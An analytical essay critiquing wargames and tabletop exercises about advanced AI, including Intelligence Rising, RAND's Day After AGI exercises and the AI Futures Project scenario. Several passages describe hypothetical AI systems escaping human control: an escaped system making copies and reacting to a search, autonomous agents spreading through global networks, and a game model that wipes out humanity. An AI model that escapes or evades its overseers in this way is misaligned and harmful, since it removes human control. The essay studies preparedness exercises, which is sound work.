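The rules left room for new strategies. Cancian and colleagues recruited outside players partly because the design team kept returning to plans it already thought were best. Most of the newcomers' ideas failed, but some worked, and a few led to further research and new scenarios. Several players also pointed out that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, and the designers added them. The rules were therefore not identical in every run, although the report's summary says they were. When a game is run many times, its designers can incorporate a new idea between runs even if the rules would not allow it during play.

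Defenders of rules-based games also reply that critics can challenge and change published assumptions. The CSIS designers did this when they tested weaker ship defences, with a quarter of the missiles hitting. The change helped Taiwan's side because China had more ships exposed to attack. If history is a better guide than weapons tests, the base scenario may therefore have made the invasion look easier than it would be. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the assumptions in Pentagon games are not public, so critics can't correct them in this way.

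The reply is good, but it covers only what the designers publish. Cancian and colleagues left out many technical details for length and invited readers to ask for them. They also had to keep some models private until a security review, because one author holds a clearance. And a critic can correct an interception rate much more easily than an omission, because a table doesn't show which moves the designer never considered.

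### The data that a game about advanced AI would lack

The CSIS designers could draw on counts of ships and missiles, satellite pictures of airfields, weapons tests, and records of past missile attacks and several large amphibious landings. They still had to guess about morale, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

A game about an escaped AI system could use some similar data. Its designers could find out where large data centres are, how long their backup generators last, how quickly companies have responded to past cyberattacks and how long courts take to issue an order. But they would have little basis for estimating how many copies the system had made, how likely investigators were to find them, or what the system would do once it noticed the search, because there is no set of past cases equivalent to the 124 missiles fired at ships that were defending themselves.

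Multiplying guesses makes the problem worse. Suppose that regaining control takes four steps, and that experts put the chance of success at each step, given that the earlier ones have worked, between 50 and 90 per cent. The chance that all four succeed is then between 6 and 66 per cent. Running the game 24 times with the middle values would teach a designer very little, even if the designer published all these figures.

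To use the method of history, a designer must answer a question that Cancian and colleagues quote from the political scientist Barry Posen: "What is this a case of?" An escaped AI system might resemble a computer worm, a fugitive spy or a rich, hostile company. Each comparison would give the authorities different odds, and the designer would have to choose one before play began. The CSIS rule about demonstrated capabilities would be even harder to apply, because a designer who followed it strictly might have to exclude the abilities the game was meant to explore.

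An experiment like SIGNAL would be easier, because it produces its own data about people. Researchers could give half the groups a confirmed report that a system has escaped and the other half an ambiguous one, then compare how many order a shutdown. They would not need to know whether the shutdown would work if the game ended when players gave the order.

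## Intelligence Rising, from free role-play to partial rules

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Its designers had no data comparable to the missile tests and landing records behind the CSIS tables. They began with free adjudication, added rules later, and have written about both versions.

The game dates from July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*. Avin spent the next two years developing the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

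### The facilitator's "world model"

The early games had almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and company bosses to campaigners and United Nations officials. They could try anything they had time for. A game lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Each turn, players negotiated and took private and public actions, and then the facilitator announced how the world had changed.

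The facilitator decided what the actions achieved, sometimes with a random number generator. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or beliefs about how AI, companies and governments work. They tried to keep these beliefs sound by following AI research closely. After each game they also revealed any secret events and asked the players to record disagreements with the rulings.

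Verdy's umpires also had to explain their rulings afterwards. But many of them had fought in battles like the ones they judged, while nobody running a game in 2018 had seen a company build an AGI.

In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. Somebody had developed AGI, and sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was about to send 10,000 people to live on Mars. The players' choices influenced this future, but the facilitator decided how technology progressed and what effects each action had. The facilitator presumably also made up figures such as the 17.1 per cent, although they look like the output of an economic model.

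Under the designers' sensible rule of thumb, about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks the real organisation has only a 10 per cent chance of doing. The rule allows some surprises that RAND's referees might have rejected as out of character, but keeps them rare.

### Why the designers added rules

The free games covered many subjects, including espionage, social robots, religion and unemployment, often with five or more in a single game. This variety made it hard for Avin and colleagues to find patterns. If one game about European regulators ends well and another about rival armies ends badly, the difference could come from almost anything. They expected a more constrained game to make patterns easier to detect.

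CSER also gives some practical reasons. Rules made the experience more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part fully, and reduced the expertise needed to run a game.

In September 2019 the designers and several collaborators met in Oxford for five days and built the first structured version. It had eight roles. The American and Chinese governments each had a president and a defence minister, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese company Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. Players received written sheets describing their organisations and characters.

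The designers based this choice of teams partly on the free games. They had tried other roles and found that organisations that neither did AI research nor had authority over those that did had few options and rarely changed the outcome. They may well be right, but their evidence came from games in which a facilitator decided what those organisations achieved. If the facilitator doubts that a campaign group can stop a company, the group will usually fail. Later games offered few chances to test that judgement, because the designers had left such groups out of the standard teams.

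### Dice for research, judgment for policy

The rules are strictest about research. A "technology tree" shows which AI technologies a team must develop before it can start on others, and which products each one makes possible. In the 2019 version, each team divided a few points of "talent", representing its researchers, between projects. It rolled one die for each point assigned to a project, and could keep the work secret.

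Apart from research, a team can attempt almost anything, but it gets only two policy actions per turn, so it has to choose which problems to address. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft power (its influence), hard power (its military strength) and cyber power. The facilitator uses these scores to resolve policy actions, and the results can raise or lower the scores. All the teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything together.

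The designers began testing an online version in April 2020 because of the pandemic. They added conditions under which a team wins or everyone loses, and "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. They also simplified the technology tree to two lanes, one for AI that works with language and models of the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The original tree had overwhelmed some players, who picked research projects at random or settled for the first one that looked good enough.

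The top of the tree is radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, RTAI can be an AGI that pursues its own goals or a large collection of specialised AI services.

The structured game is semi-rigid because it uses rules to adjudicate research and leaves most policy to the facilitator. In the CSIS invasion game, by contrast, the designers fixed the main political decisions in advance and used rules to resolve the fighting. Political decisions make up most of Intelligence Rising, and the facilitator has the most freedom in adjudicating them.

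### One turn

The turn below combines features of the 2019 and online versions. The numbers and the way of rolling for policy actions are invented.

Alphabet has four points of talent and puts three into a more capable language system and one into safety research. Each point gives a project one die, and the project succeeds if at least one die shows a 5 or a 6. The language system therefore has a 70 per cent chance of success (1 − (2/3)³) and the safety research 33 per cent, whoever the facilitator is. When the dice are rolled, the language system succeeds and the safety research fails.

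China uses a policy action to try to secretly steal Alphabet's research. China has a cyber power of 5, and Alphabet has 3. The facilitator tells each side to roll a die and add its cyber power, and China succeeds if its total is higher, which gives it a 72 per cent chance. If Alphabet had pooled its defences with the US government to reach 6, China's chance would have been 28 per cent. China wins the roll. Since everyone acts at the same time, the facilitator must also decide whether China gets Alphabet's new system or only what Alphabet had at the start of the turn.

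Meanwhile, the US government tries to nationalise Alphabet's AI laboratory. The facilitator represents the company's legal challenge as a contest of soft power. Both sides have a score of 4 and the company wins ties, so the government has a 42 per cent chance of success. Another facilitator might also require a roll of 4 or more on a separate die to represent opposition in Congress, which would halve the chance to 21 per cent.

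Finally, Alphabet's new system puts many people out of work. Under the rules, concern about these job losses lowers global stability from 7 to 6 out of 10.

| Event | What the rules settle | What the facilitator settles |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's research | What it may research, and the odds | Very little |
| China's theft | The two cyber scores | How to roll, and what China steals |
| Nationalisation | The two soft power scores | Which checks to require, and how much control the government gains |
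| Unemployment | The concern and the loss of stability | What the unrest looks like, and whether a team's response reduces it |

If the government succeeds, it controls the leading AI project, which probably affects the rest of the game more than any single research roll. Two facilitators are also most likely to set different odds for this attempt.

### Forty-three games and three facilitators

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games of the online version between September 2020 and July 2024, some of them in person, and reviewed them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Their co-author Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, organised the review. Each facilitator separately listed what he had learned about the future of AI, what kept happening in the games and how his views had changed. The three then worked together to sort their answers into 12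 clusters of recurring events.

They acknowledge the weaknesses of this method. All three had helped to design the game, and they say they pushed its stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly". They also shared lessons with each other between games, so a pattern that all three noticed does not count as three independent observations.

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but only 17 games have one. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator wrote a report for the client. At least 15 or so games have neither, and for those the facilitators would have had to rely on memory, in some cases years later. They mostly describe frequency in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether something happened 12 times or 30.

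The preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists 43 games, 33 of which had only one facilitator. Avin ran 12 of these alone, Gruetzemacher 11 and Fox 10. Comparing how these games ended could show whether, say, American nationalisation succeeded much more often under one facilitator than under the others. The groups and dates also differed, so a gap would not prove that the facilitator had caused it, but a large one would be worth investigating.

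The players were not typical of future decision-makers either. At least 39 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about the risks of AI. Such players understand the subject, but they are also likely to share the facilitators' assumptions and less likely to challenge rulings based on them.

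The attempt to make the game easier to run seems to have had limited success. The facilitators still describe adjudication as challenging, because players can try anything and a ruling may require knowledge of AI research, business strategy or relations between great powers. The team has been adding facilitators since 2023, which should eventually show how well people who did not design the game can run it.

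### Governments that fall behind

In most games, companies develop AI faster than governments can respond. Government players usually deal with problems that have already appeared, and some are still working on misinformation or data rules when a company is close to RTAI. Global stability starts at 7 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The facilitators present this as a lesson for policymakers, and expect them always to be catching up with the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of development or invest in foresight.

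But the designers also say they built the game so that, unless governments act early, companies race ahead and create concerns for governments to deal with. The limit of two policy actions probably adds to the effect, because a turn lasts two years and a real government has separate departments that can work on misinformation, unemployment and AI safety at the same time.

The players' choices still contributed to governments falling behind, since they could have acted early and mostly didn't. But with only two actions per turn, the pattern mainly illustrates a view of government that the designers already held. The designers could test how much the players' choices mattered by giving governments four actions per turn. If governments still fell behind, the pattern would be better evidence about how people think in those roles.

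### Deploying before it is safe

No team delayed deploying RTAI because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks. In nearly every game, at least one team had championed AI safety. Some groups agreed to pause before anyone reached RTAI, and the facilitators found that this often prevented a catastrophe.

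The players are more responsible for this pattern than for the slow governments, because they made the decision themselves when somebody had just reminded them of the alternative. The victory conditions also encouraged them to deploy. Suppose a team's system is 60 per cent likely to be safe now and 80 per cent likely after another turn, but waiting gives a rival a 50 per cent chance of deploying first, with a system that is 60 per cent likely to be safe.

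| Decision | Chance that the team wins safely | Chance that the world is safe, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 60% | 60% |
| Wait one turn | 40% | 70% |

A player should wait if they only want humanity to survive, but deploy if they want to win. Real companies also want to win, so the incentive is somewhat realistic. But a player who has spent four hours on a game may care more about winning it than about imaginary people, whose lives they can risk without real consequences.

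Several teams often reach RTAI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and a single failure usually means a bad ending. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent for two systems and 51 per cent for three. Separate rolls make the failures independent. But if the teams had used the same safety research, their systems might well succeed or fail together, and a second or third system would add less risk.

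Even when all the teams have agreed to slow down and kept their promises, the facilitator typically asks for a dice roll to decide whether the world survives. The facilitators write that leaving humanity's future to dice is unacceptable and that the games have taught them to respect the role of chance. Respecting chance is a reasonable attitude to an uncertain technology, but the role of chance can't count as a finding of the games because the designers chose to include the dice.

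The facilitators also admit that they differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. If a team had finished three of five safety projects, one facilitator might ask for a 4 or more on a ten-sided die (a 70 per cent chance) and another for a 7 or more (40 per cent). The same moves would be much more likely to end in disaster under the second facilitator.

The three could measure this with little effort by writing down the final positions from some old games and independently setting the odds for each one. If their odds were close, critics would have less reason to dismiss the endings as one person's opinion.

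### Nationalisation and the source of a recommendation

Nationalisation usually works better for China than for the United States. The facilitators conclude that China is more successful at coordinating safe RTAI development, largely because it can nationalise its technology companies more easily. They recommend that governments study nationalisation early, and that the United States consider preparing the legal powers for it now.

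The difference partly reflects the facilitators' own rulings. In a table of recurring events, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* gives examples of the extra checks that American nationalisation had to pass, including one for opposition in Congress and one for the company's legal challenge. The facilitators believed that nationalisation was acceptable in China but not in the West, and they set the odds accordingly. Their belief is plausible, and many experts on American law would probably agree with it, but the games can't confirm it. A reader who sees only the recommendation might think they had.

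They also mention nationalisation as an action that different facilitators resolved differently. Some of the variation between games must therefore come from the facilitator, though nobody outside the team can tell how much.

The players' behaviour reinforced the Chinese advantage. People playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns at the same table planning together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and no rule, ruling or instruction required them to cooperate. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators found many of them less comfortable in Chinese roles. The close alliance may be a good guess about Beijing or a common Western stereotype. Running the game with Chinese officials would help show which.

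Broken agreements have similarly mixed causes. In the few games with a treaty to slow down or develop RTAI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one cheated. The players made that choice, but only after the facilitator had offered it to all of them, including any who hadn't thought of cheating. At least one team is also likely to cheat even if each team rarely does. If each of four teams independently had a 16 per cent chance of cheating, somebody would cheat in about half of the games.

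### What the technology tree got right

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They wanted players to feel that it could surprise them, and they wanted to keep the politics recognisable, since few people can role-play a president in 2100. In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed the accelerated timeline among the game's limitations and said they warned players about it after every game.

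By 2024 the fast version had proved closer to reality than their own estimates. They had included a boom in popular AI products, though they had not foreseen ChatGPT specifically. They consider the tree a "surprisingly reasonable approximation" of progress up to 2024.

This is a point in favour of written rules, because a tree from 2020 could still be checked in 2024, whereas a facilitator's expectations tend to change with the news. But the designers have not published a score. A proper test would compare the turn in which each technology usually appeared with the year it arrived. The designers also deserve limited credit for the pace, since they chose it for dramatic and practical reasons. Their comparison covers only the early part of the tree. The endings depend on RTAI, and no real case of it existed in 2024.

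The game was less accurate about who would lead the race. Its companies were giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks. Start-ups later produced much of the most innovative AI. The designers had included Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. They found it hard to model OpenAI's growing influence, or the companies that released models for anyone to download. In 2019 they also treated talented researchers as the scarce resource, because so many worked at Google's DeepMind. Computing power later became so important in play that they added a mechanism for it at a participant's request.

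These omissions could affect the lessons about races. With more companies at the frontier, an agreement to slow down would need more companies to sign and give more people a chance to cheat. But a government might find small companies easier to control than Alphabet. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, and a game with two giant companies can't test this.

### Newer versions and a session in Paris

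The designers have since changed the teams and the rules. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* described games in which the companies could be OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with Google added if there were enough players. This at least partly corrects the omission of start-ups.

A bigger change came in 2023, when the designers added a "Policy Tree" based on research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. The tree presumably gives policy some of the structure that the game already gave to research. The study of 43 games leaves out every game that used the tree. Comparing games with and without it could show whether government teams fall behind less often when they have worked-out policies to choose from.

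Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race in the game is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The rules hold an American election every two turns. The facilitator considers the state of the economy, unrest and foreign interference, then rolls a die to decide the result. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues also found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Some of the upheaval after a game election may therefore come from players' difficulty in changing roles.

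TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in 2025, describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, Gruetzemacher, the moderator, told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Later, when nobody had spent anything on safety that turn, he warned them that a catastrophe was inevitable. The players kept racing, and in the game's 2027 one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

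TIME objects that the designers' belief that AGI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". The criticism is fair, and the moderator's commentary can also steer a game. In Paris, however, his warnings should have made the players more careful, so their failure to invest in safety is slightly better evidence about how people behave in a race than if he had stayed silent. The ending is much weaker evidence, because the players did not decide how dangerous the model was.

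Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wants players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Errors in the odds matter less for that purpose than for a forecast, but they still matter because players who remember the ending may also remember it as likely. The facilitators say they have seen big changes in players' beliefs, but they describe these observations as impressions and promised a separate study based on surveys and interviews. CSER says the team surveys participants before and after play and observes them during the game. Such surveys can show whether people take the risks of AI more seriously after playing, but not whether their beliefs have become more accurate.

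## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

The endings of Intelligence Rising depended partly on how its facilitators ruled. RAND, whose social scientists ran political games with referees in the 1950s, now runs exercises about advanced AI in which nobody adjudicates. A group of officials hears about a crisis and recommends a response. The group then hears a second briefing on what happened next, which the organisers wrote before the first discussion began, and makes new recommendations.

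RAND calls this the "Day After" method and first used it for nuclear crises.

### Nuclear weapons and three memos

At the end of the Cold War, the US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the exercises RAND ran to find out. The four scenarios were the Soviet Union losing central control of its arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia. In all, 239 people took part in at least one, including Pentagon staff, congressional aides, analysts and a few journalists.

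Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president and wrote him a memo at each of three steps. On the "day of", an event such as a country brandishing a new weapon changed the nuclear status quo. On the "day after", somebody had used nuclear weapons. The exercise then went back months or years to the "day before", and the group considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or reduced the damage.

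Millot and his co-authors considered a game with two sides, one playing the United States and the other a new nuclear power. They rejected it because separate games might develop so differently that nobody could compare the players' strategies, and because running them would distract the researchers from watching the players. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages would suggest more precision than they could claim.

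The chosen format made comparison easier. Most participants wanted to stay out of the crises in the Soviet Union and South Asia, where they saw no immediate threat to vital American interests. In the Middle East and Korea, the dominant groups of opinion favoured military engagement, preferably without nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues had picked the participants deliberately, so they claimed only to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, not statistically relevant results.

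RAND soon used the method for other subjects. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise about cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. The researchers changed the scenario between runs as they refined their ideas, which helped them understand a new subject but made the six groups harder to compare.

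### Two hours with the National Security Advisor

The AI version takes two hours and requires no preparation. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND revived the method in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policy made in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. The exercises are meant to show what officials would need to know in such a crisis, what capabilities they would want, and what plans, or "playbooks", should be ready beforehand.

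Ten to 16 participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which the heads of the main departments prepare advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Participants represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the job. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the briefing does not mention is the same as today.

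An expert first briefs the committee and answers questions. The participants then discuss what the crisis means, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. At the end the facilitator asks them to reassess their first response. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand, which was a full step in the nuclear exercises.

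Because the format is short, RAND can repeat it often. Around the time of the first published report, in October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios on Infinite Potential, RAND's platform for these exercises. The runs took more than 1,400 player hours, equivalent to about 13 people playing for two hours per run. The last of RAND's political games in the 1950s probably took more hours than all 52 runs. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated web page, puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

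### Robot Insurgency

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It targeted autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

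The committee meets again a week later in game time and learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories, and nobody knows their motives.

The first decision does not change this second stage. Smith and colleagues describe a "predeveloped scenario over two turns" and mention no alternative version for groups that chose differently. The exercise therefore compares decisions without adjudicating their effects.

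Suppose one group suspects China and recommends sending forces towards the Taiwan Strait, while another recommends isolating suspicious data centres and calling Beijing. A week later, the first group might be close to war. The second might have slowed the agents down, or cut off several hospitals from their records. Both groups still hear the same briefing. This is just about plausible, since the committee only advises the president and he may have ignored it, but then neither group finds out whether its advice was any good.

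How much this matters depends on the news. The attackers' identity was settled before the committee first met, so no recommendation could have changed it and an umpire would have had nothing to decide. But the agents' spread could depend on what governments did during the week. By scripting it, the designers assumed that no response the group might choose would contain the agents.

Many participants said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had spread so far. They may well be right about the situation in the briefing, but that situation was scripted, so their comments are not evidence that a quick response in the first week would have failed.

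### Four different groups

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run used the same format, roles and basic story, but the groups were very different.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
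| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

People from government filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last run. The third group consisted mostly of junior analysts. If all four groups raise the same question, raising it probably does not depend on having held a senior government post. Differences between the groups are harder to interpret, because Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. They do not list the changes.

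The courses of action could strongly influence what participants discuss. In the first turn, the fictional government is already considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. Participants in every run reasonably questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown, but they may not have thought of the shutdown themselves.

The report sometimes states how many groups raised a point. For example, all four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a way to counterattack the agents. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and participants in both disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines.

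In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group is reported to have noticed that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which would make the usual ways of contacting these people unreliable. An umpire who had thought of this could have told the other three groups that their messages weren't getting through. There was no umpire, so relying on telecommunications didn't make a plan look any worse.

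The same example shows why repetition is useful. If each group has a 25 per cent chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one notices is 68 per cent in four runs (1 − 0.75⁴) and 94 per cent in ten. As in Schelling's defence of crisis games, the idea is useful even if only one group has it. The differences between the groups don't matter either, and a mixture of backgrounds may even help.

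### Who did it?

The report's most prominent finding is that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly, because the best responses to different attackers conflict. Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States would need to act assertively to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in a broad coalition. If an AI agent was acting on its own, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks.

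Every group asked who did it, which is unsurprising because the designers had withheld the answer and made the uncertainty one of the main problems of the first turn. RAND's 1995 exercises had also highlighted the lack of an adequate warning system that could tell a strategic cyberattack from espionage or an accident.

The conflict between the responses is more informative because it came from the participants' reasoning about diplomacy and military strategy, which other experts can check without knowing how any of the responses would turn out.

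Participants also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning ones worth taking whoever was responsible. Their suggestions included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But whether isolating a data centre is a no-regret option depends on what else stops working, which the exercise did not establish. Participants seem to have recognised this, because they asked for estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

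The second turn has the same difficulty, but more severely. Ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Such a weapon could also destroy the backup systems participants wanted to rely on. This objection would have lowered the attack's odds of success in a matrix game, whereas in a Day After exercise somebody may raise it but the group can leave the disagreement unresolved.

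### AGI projects and a pandemic

Scripted events are less of a problem in another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). The committee learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to develop AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has crossed a threshold that it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The company could plausibly have reached that threshold whatever the committee had recommended about China.

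The report on the six runs links participants' recommendations to their beliefs. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. Recommendations also depended on whether participants thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The report therefore identifies which beliefs would have to change before the two sides could agree.

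RAND has run its scenario about biological weapons more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI merely increases the biological threat or changes it fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

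The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Because there were ten groups, one persuasive virologist is less likely to have produced this result. But it only shows what informed people would ask for. To find out whether early warning would have contained the virus, somebody would have to estimate how soon the sensors would detect it, how quickly governments would believe the warning and what they would do next.

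The scenario may also have influenced the request. People who have just heard that a virus escaped and caused a pandemic are likely to want earlier warning of the next one, and people who don't know who attacked them are likely to want help with attribution. The requests may still be right, but the designers chose which weakness the participants saw.

### FlowGPT in three European capitals

RAND Europe has since used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of the Cabinet.

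Criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting its own failure and harming a strategic asset. The government also cannot independently assess the model and has to rely on what the developer chooses to tell it.

The second turn introduces a competitor that is just as capable and has few safety constraints. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use because the criminals have an alternative.

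A Cabinet that had forced the developer to improve its safeguards would face the same competitor as one that had done nothing. This is plausible, since pressure on one company would probably not stop another from releasing a model. But it means that officials would learn that control over a single developer may not last, whatever they decided. The exercise did not test that lesson, although officials did have to think about what they would do if it were true.

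Some findings have better evidence behind them because observers could watch the behaviour directly. For example, the officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Real ministers with the same information might well do the same. This supports the recommendation to agree on thresholds in advance, although a bad threshold could also delay a response.

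The claim that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis has less support. Each session had only one Cabinet, so there was presumably no foreign government to negotiate with. If so, the claim must come from the script or from the officials' experience of real negotiations, and that experience may be a good reason to believe it.

Shamir and colleagues mainly report issues that came up across all three sessions. Each country had only one group, so a difference between the French and German sessions could reflect national policy or who attended. Giving the same briefing to ten groups from each country could begin to separate these two causes.

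### Nobody to push back

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a group can decide to isolate a data centre without worrying that the AI agents will notice and move to another one. The agents never communicate with the participants, who said they needed to better understand what such a system's goals might be. Every group thought that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI agent and wanted a confidential channel for arranging it, but nobody played China, so nobody could refuse, demand something in return or suspect an American trick.

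In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by contrast, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of past cyber operations played China against members of the US Congress. Such an opponent can expose a weak plan by attacking it, but the result depends on how well the agent imitates China.

A Day After exercise is not a wargame by the British and NATO handbooks' definitions, but RAND calls the series both "exercises" and "games". The name matters little if the sponsor knows how the exercise was run, but an official who hears that a plan came out of a "game" may assume that someone played against it.

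Even without an umpire, the results still depend on judgment. Notetakers recorded the capabilities that participants asked for and those that the discussion only implied would be useful. RAND analysts who had observed the sessions then reviewed the notes and identified the issues that the decisions had depended on. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about what a discussion implied, and the Robot Insurgency report gives no measure of how often they would. RAND could give the same notes to a second team and compare its list with the published one. This would be equivalent to the second-umpire test and would cost much less than another run with 11 officials.

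### What RAND claims

Smith and colleagues call their report an "initial view" and say that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive and includes only what came up in the exercises. They also say it is unclear how a loss of control might happen in reality. They would need enough runs, and further analysis, to judge which policies are best. Girven describes the platform's goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

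RAND makes a stronger claim on its web page, that the games help people to "test strategies", and Girven hopes they can help people design interventions that "hold up under uncertainty". More runs would not be enough to support these claims. If 100 groups recommend isolating the data centres, RAND will learn that the idea is popular among the people it invites, but not whether isolation would contain the agents. Goldhamer and Speier made a similar claim, but their games at least had referees and opposing teams.

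RAND's plans for future runs make better use of the format. Some groups may be able to identify the attacker quickly, while others may receive a scenario in which the government has invested in protecting critical infrastructure. If the rest of the briefing stays the same, RAND can compare these groups with ones that had neither advantage. If eight out of ten groups with quick attribution recommended calling Beijing, compared with three out of ten without it, that would be some evidence that attribution changes the advice a president receives. RAND would not need to know how Beijing would answer to make this comparison.

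The infrastructure version is harder to interpret. RAND wants to learn how much such capabilities would help in the crisis, but the designers have to decide how many power stations the new protection saved and write that number into the briefing before the exercise starts.

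## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

RAND writes its second briefing before the participants have said anything, whereas the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, leaves much more to a facilitator during play. In 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, by early 2028. It also runs a tabletop exercise that starts partway through this scenario.

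According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* is a call for a developer to build an online version with characters run by language models. Its examples of roles are the US president, China and the head of a leading AI company.

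The organisers do not seem to have published a rule book, and one reader of the public summary found "precious little mechanical information" in it. Players' accounts suggest free adjudication with a few dice, in which players try whatever they like and the facilitator decides the outcome. It is unclear whether players announce their actions aloud or submit them in writing.

### What the scenario fixes

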